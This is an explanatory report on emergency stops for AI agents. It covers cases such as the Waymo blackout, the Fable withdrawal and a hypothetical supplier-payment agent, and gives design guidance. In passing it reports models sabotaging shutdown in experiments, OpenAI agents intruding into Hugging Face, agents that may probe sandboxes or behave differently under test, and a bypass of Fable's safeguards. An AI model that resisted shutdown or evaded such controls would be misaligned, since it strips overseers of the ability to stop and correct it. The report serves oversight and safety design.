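On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

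Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some signals were out from noon without causing the cars notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

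Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, though it notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably mistook stops for cars, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours.

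SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The city emergency director testified that the mayor then tried to reach Waymo's executives and got through almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

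Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline and the service handling the cars' requests seem to have shared staff or some other limited resource, so the city could not get a prompt response from Waymo for the same reason the cars could not. Police and firefighters ended up with the work by default. The emergency director said city crews had to move many of the cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two cases known to the company.

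It is unclear how short of staff Waymo was. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation within one hour, 70 people could have handled them at 36 seconds each. The real demand was presumably lower, since the cars asked only in some cases and the outage lasted many hours. But fewer people may have been on duty in December, or each check may have taken much longer, and the assistants also served other cities. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many cars it had per remote operator. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) found a similar lack of openness across the industry.

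Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since signals had been dark for five hours before the backlog formed. But the cars' design contributed too, because a car that had asked for confirmation waited until somebody answered, with no deadline and no default action. Driving on without an answer might have been dangerous, but a car could pull over after a minute if it had room.

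Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less after an earthquake, when the requests might be about rubble or damaged roads. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. Staff who treat each request separately may therefore clear a car to move while other cars still block it.

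### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A receiver can also be another AI model. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models within hours and had to find replacements. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon then showed US officials a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and on Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals.

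*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that evening that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order (Willison, 2026).

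The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Customers then needed a replacement, whether or not the order was justified. Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, arguing that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had not taken the problem seriously enough.

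The error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable in its Copilot coding assistant for three days, listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as still available. Customers therefore had a named replacement, but the message did not transfer any work to it, so a program that relied on Fable would stop unless its developers had written a fallback.

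Anthropic could perhaps have redirected all requests automatically. Perez notes that Fable's safeguards already diverted some sensitive requests to a weaker model. Automatic switching would have kept more services running, but it would have given the work to a model that some customers had never tested for the job. That may be acceptable for billing questions but riskier for medical advice.

A weaker replacement can also overload the staff who handle the messages it doesn't resolve. Suppose the energy supplier's desk receives 1,000 messages a day and its main model resolves 900, leaving 100 for staff. If the backup resolves only 800, staff receive 200. If they can handle 120 a day, the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 1,440 after 18 days, about as long as Fable was unavailable. The supplier can estimate the extra load beforehand by sending a small share of its ordinary messages to the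 backup and counting how many it resolves.

Security executives quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise companies to list which processes depend on which models, prepare fallbacks for the most important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for the loss of Fable but would be useless if all of Anthropic's services failed. A second American provider would solve that problem but might not protect a foreign customer from another US government order.

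The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends running advanced models locally to guard against a foreign shutdown, which customers can do by downloading open-weight models. But the university's researchers warn that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at home. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, those allies' main supply and fallback could both depend on US decisions.

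Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable's global return the next day. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as soon as possible, so customers on those platforms had to plan for a longer gap.

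Fable also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that, in the company's own tests, blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and blocked requests now went to Opus 4.8. Customers who had moved their work to another model therefore had reason to test Fable again before moving it back.

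## Stopping AI agents and the work they leave unfinished

When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026, some customers' agents may have been partway through a job. An agent can send messages, change records and spend money, and stopping it doesn't undo any of that. Whoever stops an agent therefore has to make sure it has stopped everywhere, then find out what it had already done.

### How an AI agent works

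An agent is built around a model, which only produces text. In an agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, the model might receive an invoice and the company's instructions, and output a request to pay a timber merchant $5,000. The request has no effect until a separate, ordinary program reads it and sends an instruction to the bank. The program then adds the bank's reply to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the invoices run out or something stops it.

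The program acts through tools, functions that each do one job, such as searching the accounts, sending an email or making a payment. To use the bank's payment service, it needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that show it has permission. The program and the model usually run on different companies' servers. Perez uses "the program" as shorthand for what are normally several pieces of software, including one that runs the model and others that connect it to each tool.

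Perez points out that a model's output has no effect unless the program running the model carries it out, even if that output resists a shutdown. The program is ordinary software, so a company can stop it, for example, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so these controls need to be outside the agent.

For example, the company could instruct the model never to pay more than $10,000, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. A check in the program is stronger, but an agent with a tool for running code on the same server might be able to change it. The agent can't raise a limit that the bank enforces unless its credentials allow it to.

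### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where somebody can halt an agent:

| Place | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The use of that tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool | The company using the agent |
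| The program's server | The program | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere | The company using the agent, or a cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model's answers to requests | The program, including actions already under way | The model's provider |
| The computing hardware | Access to processors | Work on processors that somebody already has | A chip maker or regulator |
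| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | An electricity company or data centre |

If the model has just produced a list of ten payments, the program may send all ten after the model has stopped. Blocking the payment interface prevents this. But an agent that also has an email tool might then email the list to the bank, perhaps only because a developer wrote a rule for handling outages. Shutting down the program's server would stop both routes, unless the company has set the server to restart crashed programs automatically.

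Halts at the bottom of the table affect many more people. Taking the model's servers offline cuts off every customer who uses them, and cutting the power to a data centre stops the work of companies that have nothing to do with the agent. A power cut can also corrupt the logs the company needs to find out which payments went through. Halts built into the hardware are still mostly an idea. Export controls govern who can buy advanced processors but do not stop owners from running them. Perez cites a proposal for processors that would work only with a periodically renewed licence key.

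The company that uses the agent usually controls the interfaces and often the program's server, so it can act there without waiting for anyone else. It should block the tools first, then pause the program, copy the logs and only then shut down the server. Perez stresses that even stopping the agent at all six places would not recall a sent email or reverse a completed payment.

### Stopping an agent that pays suppliers

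On a Friday at 2 p.m., the company's agent starts paying 60 invoices of $5,000 each, one every 20 seconds. At 2:11, a clerk notices that the timber merchant's bank details were changed the day before because of an email that nobody had checked. The clerk presses the stop button on the agent's control page, which blocks the payment interface and pauses the program.

When a clerk stops an AI agent that is paying invoices, the agent can pause immediately or finish the current invoice first. Finishing takes a few more seconds but leaves the accounts consistent, because the agent records each payment in the ledger after sending it. If the clerk suspected that an attacker was controlling the agent, an immediate halt would be better, even if it left a payment unrecorded.

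The clerk's next job is to revoke the agent's credentials. Many services give a program a token, a temporary pass that it sends with each request. Some services check only that the token is genuine and has not expired, so the token can keep working after the company revokes the key used to obtain it. At three payments a minute, an agent with enough invoices could send another 180 payments, worth $900,000, if its token had an hour left, or 15 payments, worth $75,000, if it had five minutes left.

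An expiring permission also limits the damage if nobody notices the problem or if staff can't reach the agent to stop it. The permission lapses unless something renews it, much as a watchdog timer shuts down a machine when the resets stop. A person or a monitoring program outside the agent should renew it, since an agent that renews its own permission could continue indefinitely. A permission can be limited by amount as well as by time. If the bank allows the agent to spend $50,000 before a person has to approve more, the agent must stop after ten payments, however fast it makes them.

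When permissions are short-lived, a breakdown in the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it, even though nothing is wrong with the agents. The company has to choose a permission lifetime long enough to survive brief faults, and design the work so that an interrupted agent can resume safely.

The agent probably also has credentials for other systems, such as email and accounting. It may have started helper agents with their own access, or scheduled a payment reminder for Monday. The company needs a list of all of these before an emergency, because searching for them takes time. Staff also need their own access to the bank. If they can cancel payments only through the agent's account, revoking its credentials will lock them out too.

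### Sorting the payments

The program's log shows 33 payments that the bank acknowledged, 2 requests that got no reply and 25 invoices that the agent had not reached. A missing reply is ambiguous, because the bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and lost contact before it could answer. The clerk therefore checks the bank's own records and finds that one of the two requests arrived. The 60 payments then fall into three groups:

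| Status | Payments | Amount | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | 26 | $130,000 | Hold them until someone has checked the invoices |
| Pending (the bank will release them at 4 p.m.) | 14 | $70,000 | Cancel them before 4 p.m. |
| Completed | 20 | $100,000 | Ask for the return of any that were wrong |

The pending payments come first because they have a deadline. Cancelling one and sending it again later might cost $25 in staff time and late fees, while paying a fraudster could lose the company the full $5,000. Under the formula for when a stop is worth its cost, the company should cancel any payment with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. Checking an invoice takes five minutes, so a clerk who starts by 2:40 can check all 14 by 3:50. The company should cancel any payment not checked by then, since it can still pay an honest supplier on Monday.

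The clerk finds two more suppliers with suspicious bank details and cancels their payments. The other 12 can go ahead.

### Reversing completed payments

The payment to the false timber merchant is among the 20 that have already gone through. The company can't delete it, but it can try a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Whether this works depends largely on who received the money. If the agent had paid an honest supplier twice, the supplier could send the extra money back or deduct it from the next invoice. To recover the false merchant's payment, the company's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but this usually requires the recipient's agreement, and a fraudster will probably have moved the money already.

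*Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a general method for handling long jobs that fail partway. The designer divides the job into steps and prepares a compensating step for each one. If the job fails after the third step, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. In the timber merchant's case, the agent sent the payment, marked the invoice as paid and emailed the supplier to say so. Working backwards, the company would send a correction, reopen the invoice and ask the bank for the money back. If it suspects fraud, however, it should contact the bank first, because delay makes the money harder to recover.

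Reopening the invoice is easy to forget. The real timber merchant is still owed $5,000, but the ledger shows the invoice as paid. The ledger also shows the two cancelled payments as made. Unless someone corrects these entries, all three suppliers will have to chase their money.

A compensating transaction rarely restores things to exactly how they were. The supplier has still read the mistaken email, and the bank may charge for tracing the payment. It is better to leave hard-to-reverse steps until as late as possible. If the company had scheduled every payment for release at 4 p.m., it could have cancelled the false one without loss. Suppliers would have received their money up to two hours later, but few would have minded.

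### Restarting without paying twice

On Monday, someone might run the whole list of 60 invoices again. But 32 of those payments have already gone through, 20 before the stop and 12 that the bank released afterwards, so running the list again could pay $160,000 twice.

The company can prevent this by making payments idempotent, which means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Setting a customer's address twice leaves the same address, but sending $5,000 twice pays out $10,000. To make a payment idempotent, the program can attach a unique number to it, called an idempotency key. If the bank has already handled that number, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The program should derive the number from the invoice, because if it generates a new one for each attempt, the bank will treat a repeated request as a new payment.

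Some services delete these numbers after a day or so, so a number from Friday may offer no protection on Monday. Staff should therefore also compare the list with the bank statement before restarting. The company has already paid the real timber merchant's invoice once, to the wrong account, and now has to deliberately pay it again. A person should approve that payment under a new number, along with the replacements for the two payments that the clerk cancelled.

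### The record for the receiver

The company has named its accounts supervisor as the receiver for interrupted payments, with the finance manager as deputy. The record they get should include:

- the status of each of the 60 payments, with its unique number
- the reason for the stop, and the suppliers with suspicious details
- the 4 p.m. deadline for cancelling pending payments
- the emails and ledger entries that the agent produced
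- the credentials that the clerk has revoked, and any scheduled tasks still to cancel

The program should compile this record from its logs and the bank's data. A summary the model writes may be easier to read, but it could leave out a payment or describe one incorrectly. The supervisor also needs authority to cancel payments and pay an urgent invoice by hand.

The 4 p.m. deadline determines how long the company can wait for someone to accept the handoff. If the supervisor has not accepted by 2:25, the record goes to the finance manager, who has until 2:40. If neither responds, the clerk cancels all 14 pending payments. Canceling them would delay 12 legitimate payments until Monday, but the company would not lose any money.

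The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they would advise the company not to give an agent this job. New Zealand's NCSC published the same joint guidance on 1 May 2026 as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The company could follow it by having the agent prepare the payments and a person release them. But someone who has to approve 60 payments in a row may stop reading them carefully, so the bank's limit would still be useful.

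### Who must reverse an agent's effects

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is interruptibility, which means that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

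Under the principle, developers build the shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model produces one step after another. The company that deploys the agent decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects. According to Bengio and colleagues, that party may be the deploying company, the platform provider or both.

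This rule is useful because it makes clear that stopping the agent does not finish the job. But the party that controls the server may be unable to reverse what happened elsewhere. If a cloud provider runs the payment agent, it can restore the agent's files, but it does not know which invoices were false and has no access to the company's bank account. The company has that access but can't take money out of a supplier's account. Making both parties responsible is also risky in an emergency, since each may wait for the other. Their contract should state who keeps the logs, who revokes each credential and who contacts the bank.

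Bengio and colleagues also recommend responses milder than a full stop. They describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Limiting the payment agent to one payment every five minutes would give the clerk time to check each invoice. Alternatively, the company could block only payments to suppliers whose bank details had changed that month.

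People can also redirect some agents, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, while they work. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt it more often. If companies rely less on approving each step, they depend more on someone noticing a problem and on the interruption working.

Several organisations want agents to have an undo function. Bengio and colleagues report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI call for mandatory undo and rollback. Google Cloud proposes grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. Undo works well for files and databases that the company controls, because the software can save a copy before each change, but it works less well once other people have built on the agent's changes. For example, if a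 clerk corrects a supplier's address on Friday evening, restoring that morning's copy of the database will erase the correction.

Staff may also need to restore an agent's memory. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and the payment agent might have noted the false bank details. If the company issued new credentials and restarted the agent, it could make the same mistake again. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to save checkpoints of an agent's memory so that staff can return it to an earlier state. The company would have to choose a checkpoint from before Thursday, when the false email arrived.

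Much of the companion report describes measures that companies and research groups have proposed or built, without comparing how well they work in an emergency. Perez cites a survey that found many deployed agents still lack rollback, and a review of 30 agents whose developers disclosed almost nothing about their stop features. A company that buys an agent should therefore test the stop itself. It could run the agent with dummy invoices and a test bank account, stop it at random moments, and check that the record matches what the test bank received.

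### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the payment example, the company that stops the agent also owns it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected and ended the intrusion.

According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not stop the program or the model behind the attack. OpenAI could have stopped both, but it did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

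Stopping the attack on one victim's systems does not prevent the agents from attacking another victim. If Hugging Face had identified OpenAI as the operator on the first day, it could have asked the company to halt the agents at their source. It would also have needed an emergency contact who could act on the request, since a message to a general support address might have gone unanswered for days.

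The incident also revealed a place to halt agents that was missing from Perez's list, the shared channel that the test's roughly 1,200 agents used to coordinate. Cutting off that channel would have made it harder for them to work together, but each agent could have continued alone, so the operator would still have had to stop every one of them.

### The British guidance of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, says the advice is for organisations of all sizes, including public bodies.

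The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communications with the servers that run the model. It also recommends separating the agent's program, the supporting systems and the model where possible. This makes a halt more precise, because staff can, for example, cut a payment agent's connection to the model without disabling the system that stores its logs.

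Other parts of the advice limit what an agent can do before anyone stops it. Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials it needs for its task, preferably short-lived ones. If the payment agent used a clerk's account, revoking its access would also lock out the clerk, and the bank's records would not show which of them had made a payment. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and services the agent can reach. Where possible, network connections should be off by default, with access only to services on an approved list. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox, so organisations still need to monitor the agents and be able to intervene.

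The advice also covers the problem that Hugging Face faced. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations whose agents communicate with other companies' systems should make it as easy as possible for those companies to see where the activity comes from. An agent could, for example, include its operator's name and an emergency phone number in each request. This helps when an agent goes wrong by accident, but much less when an attacker has disguised an agent or when an agent has escaped from a test and no longer uses the connection that identifies it.

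An immediate halt also requires someone with the authority to order it. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's operation. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent at once, "without a meeting". Checkmarx builds agents with such controls, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice is sound. An agent can work all night, after the clerk who knows how to stop it has gone home. If nobody is on call, the company using the agent can set the agent's permission to make payments to expire when the clerk's shift ends.

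## Which rules of machine safety carry over to AI

ISO wrote its emergency stop standard for machinery, so it does not apply to a software agent that pays suppliers. The standard's rules are still a useful test for any AI stop that people compare to a red button. Most of them carry over well when one company controls the agent and everything it runs on, but less well when the agent has copies elsewhere, works through other companies' systems, or has already sent payments and messages that a stop cannot recall.

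### One action that overrides everything

A clerk should be able to stop the payment agent with one click, without having to choose among six places to halt it. To meet ISO's rule, that click should block the bank connection, pause the program and revoke the agent's credentials without relying on the agent's cooperation.

Telling the agent to obey shutdown commands is not enough. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, most models became more likely to resist. These tests were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, which is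 still far too high for an emergency stop.

Penalties have a similar weakness. If an agent earns points for finishing tasks and loses 1,000 for ignoring a stop, the penalty will deter it when the task is worth 100 points. But if the task is worth 2,000, an agent that maximises its score will ignore the stop. Benavoli and colleagues, whom Perez cites, proved that an ordinary points scale cannot rule out disobedience, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The agent would have to rank obeying a stop above every other goal and use points only to choose between options that obey. Developers do not know how to build such a ranking reliably into today's language models, so the stop has to work from outside the model.

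An agent also has no single power supply for the clerk to cut. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a program that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another company's. The clerk's click therefore has to stop the program as well as the model.

### Independence from the normal controller

A storage tank's shutdown valve has its own level sensor and logic, so a fault in the normal controls does not disable it. The equivalent for the payment agent is a stop that runs on a separate server, uses credentials the agent cannot reach, and gets its information from the bank instead of the agent's log. If the clerk's control page ran on the agent's own server, an agent that overloaded the server would also take the stop button offline.

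One industrial design keeps AI out of the stop function entirely. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger. A separate controller without AI carries out the emergency shutdown. The designers classified their system as D, on a scale from A1 (AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety function) to D (AI that cannot affect one). A wrong prediction could still lead an operator to think a leak was harmless, but it would not prevent the automatic shutdown.

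It is harder to make a monitor independent of the system it checks when both are AI models. If both come from the same developer, a misleading sentence hidden in an invoice may fool both, much as heat or vibration can disable two identical sensors. A fixed spending limit at the bank is less flexible than an AI monitor, but the text of an invoice can't change it.

### Latching until a deliberate reset

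A stop should latch, meaning that it stays in effect until someone resets it. Ending the agent's program is not enough, because a server or a scheduled task may start it again. The company has to record the stop somewhere outside the agent, and every tool has to check that record before acting. The record should survive a restart, and only a named person should be able to clear it. Clearing it should allow the agent to be restarted but should not restart it automatically. If a tool cannot reach the record, it should not act, just as a machine stops when the cable to its stop button is cut.

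A robot stopped by a latched button cannot continue its work in another body, but an AI agent may continue through a copy. The stop should therefore apply to the agent's identity, so that it also blocks any copy using the same credentials. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But blocking one set of credentials would not stop a copy that had obtained another, for example by stealing an employee's password.

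### A marked span of control

MuleSoft's product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. In an emergency, the user needs to know which of these a button will stop. Halting one session could leave the same agent working in another, while halting the account could interrupt hundreds of unrelated jobs. A good label for the payment agent's button might read "Stops this agent and its four helpers. Does not cancel payments already sent."

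A worker beside a robot cell can see which machines have stopped, but the clerk has only a screen, and the list of helpers on it will be wrong if the agent has just started another. The company can reduce this risk by tying each helper's credentials to the agent's, so that revoking the agent's credentials also disables those of its helpers.

A stop can affect many more people than the person ordering it intended. Americans, for example, lost access to Fable under an order aimed at foreign nationals. Anthropic could have limited the stop to a smaller group only if it had already built a way to identify that group.

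### Periodic testing

Stops for software are easier to test repeatedly than stops for machines. Pressing a machine's stop button thousands of times would wear out its brakes, but a company can automatically stop a test copy of its AI agent once a minute. If the stop works 300 times in a row, the company can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 successful tests in a row, or about three weeks at that rate.

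Passing the tests justifies confidence only in conditions like those tested. That confidence may also disappear when the company installs a new model or adds a tool, so someone should repeat the tests after every significant change and on fixed dates.

Engineers can use records of similar relays to estimate how often a relay will fail, but they have no comparable data for an AI model. Failure rates already describe ordinary software bugs poorly, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that a machine-learning design determines how a model learns but not what it will learn. Following IEC 61508's strict development methods therefore does not make such a model dependable enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that large language models can also fail in ways that hide their errors. It describes a method that places risks in broad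 bands and records the assumptions, instead of calculating a single probability.

AI can fall far short of railway safety requirements. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80 to 99 percent, with the strictest railway safety level, SIL 4, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The two figures measure different things, but a camera system that checked the track once a second with 99 percent accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour. Many would be harmless, since the next image might correct them. Even so, proving by testing alone that the system met SIL 4 would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for one train.

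A strong reason to build the stop from simple parts, such as a switch or a spending limit, is that engineers can test them thoroughly. They still won't know how often the agent will need stopping, but they can have good evidence that the stop will work when needed.

A model may also behave differently during a test. Perez notes that models often suspect they are being tested, whereas a light curtain cannot distinguish an inspector's hand from a worker's. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, but a model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Testers should therefore also run an agent that tries to keep working after the stop, and check that the bank refuses its payments.

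### No substitute for safeguards

This rule matters more for AI agents than for machines, because stopping an agent often does not undo the harm. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, and supplies might take days to recover.

The company should therefore apply safety measures in the same order as a machine designer, starting with inherently safe design. An agent that can only draft payments is like a robot with a drive too weak to injure anyone. If the agent has to send payments itself, limits on amounts and recipients serve the same purpose as a fence around a machine. The stop button comes after these measures, to handle failures they don't prevent.

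### Approval before an action and a stop after it

Some safeguards for AI agents may act too late to prevent harm. In its risk-management profile for AI agents, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that a person review an agent's work once the agent crosses a threshold, such as a certain time without supervision or a certain number of requests to other software. It also recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses a threshold.

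Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that an agent may plan, use several tools and delegate work within a single run, so it will have made the important decisions before it reaches the threshold for review. If a payment agent has to pause for review after 50 requests, for example, the review comes too late to prevent a false payment at request 12. The commentary argues that a person should approve risky actions before the agent carries them out.

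The objection holds for thresholds that only count activity, but a threshold can also block an action in advance. The bank's spending limit, for example, blocks the payment that would exceed it. Designers should therefore put the check before the action and measure something close to the harm, such as money spent or records deleted.

An agent that needs human approval still needs a stop mechanism. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, recommends giving agents narrow permissions and requiring human approval for consequential actions. Perez points out that neither measure halts a system that is already running. A person may approve a payment on the evidence available and learn an hour later that it was fraudulent, when the agent has moved on to other work.

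Advance approval and a way to stop the agent work best together. Suppose a false invoice arrives every five days for 100 days, and a supplier complains 12 days after the agent pays a fraudster instead. A company that stops the agent at the first complaint but has no approver pays three false invoices, on days 5, 10 and 15. A company that has an approver who misses every fourth false invoice, but no way to stop the agent, pays five. A company with both pays only one, on day 20, because the complaint arrives on day 32, before the approver's next mistake on day 40.

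The Stanford commentary does not reject stops, despite its title. It promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls, which includes a kill switch, a way to reverse changes, and limits on an agent's speed and spending. It also criticises the Berkeley profile for treating shutdown as a single event, because stopping one agent does not stop the agents it has delegated work to.

### The staged protocol in ARC-2

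A robot that is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair should not simply freeze when its software detects a problem. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, therefore separate two decisions that designers often combine, withdrawing a robot's permission to work independently and stopping its motion. They propose six steps:

| Step | What it could mean during the lift | Closest idea in machine safety |
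|---|---|---|
| Fallback mode | The robot keeps only the functions it needs to finish safely | Restricted operating mode |
| Reduced speed and autonomy | It moves slowly and accepts no new tasks | Speed limit near people |
| Safe intermediate state | It returns the patient to a supported position | Safe state |
| Handoff | It asks a qualified person to take over within a stated time | Takeover request |
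| Controlled stop | It stops if nobody takes over in time | Stop category 1 or 2 |
| Emergency stop | It may lose power at once, at any point in the task, after a breach such as excessive force | Stop category 0 |

The last two steps come directly from the stop categories in IEC 60204-1. Eide and Holt also cite ISO's rule that an emergency stop must not replace safeguards. Their main addition is the work that comes before a controlled stop, including a named qualification for the person who takes over and a plan for when nobody suitable is available.

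They also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A collision triggers the protocol immediately, while a worsening overall score may only lead to closer monitoring. The logic is the same as slowing a process on weak evidence and stopping it on stronger evidence.

The early steps depend on equipment that may be the source of the problem. If the robot can no longer recognise people, letting it finish the lift could be more dangerous than stopping. Eide and Holt mention an established design in which a simpler, proven controller takes over from a faulty one, but their protocol does not require it. The simpler controller could lower the patient without using the failed software.

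An emergency stop can also be dangerous if the robot needs power to stay upright. It can be difficult even to find out which kind of stop a robot performs. In the trial in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the robot's response resembled a controlled stop, but whether or when it cut power to its motors could not be confirmed.

The protocol could also work for the payment agent, which could slow down, finish recording the current invoice and hand the rest to the accounts supervisor. But if an attacker might control the agent, the company should skip those steps and block its access at once.

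Nobody has shown that the protocol works. Eide and Holt report no trials or simulations and give no trigger thresholds or time limits for the steps. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs its own safety rating. Their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Eide and Holt acknowledge that attackers could falsify the monitoring data to force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem.

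The proposal covers restarting more fully. A suspended robot would first work with a person confirming every consequential action, then complete a supervised trial and an audit. If it had lost its permission entirely, it would also need new certification. Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems, so a clear process for returning to service makes honest reporting more likely.

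### The dispute over a general kill switch

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed laws that would require kill switches for the most powerful AI models. People disagree about kill switches partly because they use the term for different things, from a control over one developer's models to a switch that would stop AI everywhere.

Critics have a strong case against a universal switch. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, calls it "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and someone would first have to find all of it. Nguyen adds that the program around a model may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere,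 so in his view only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

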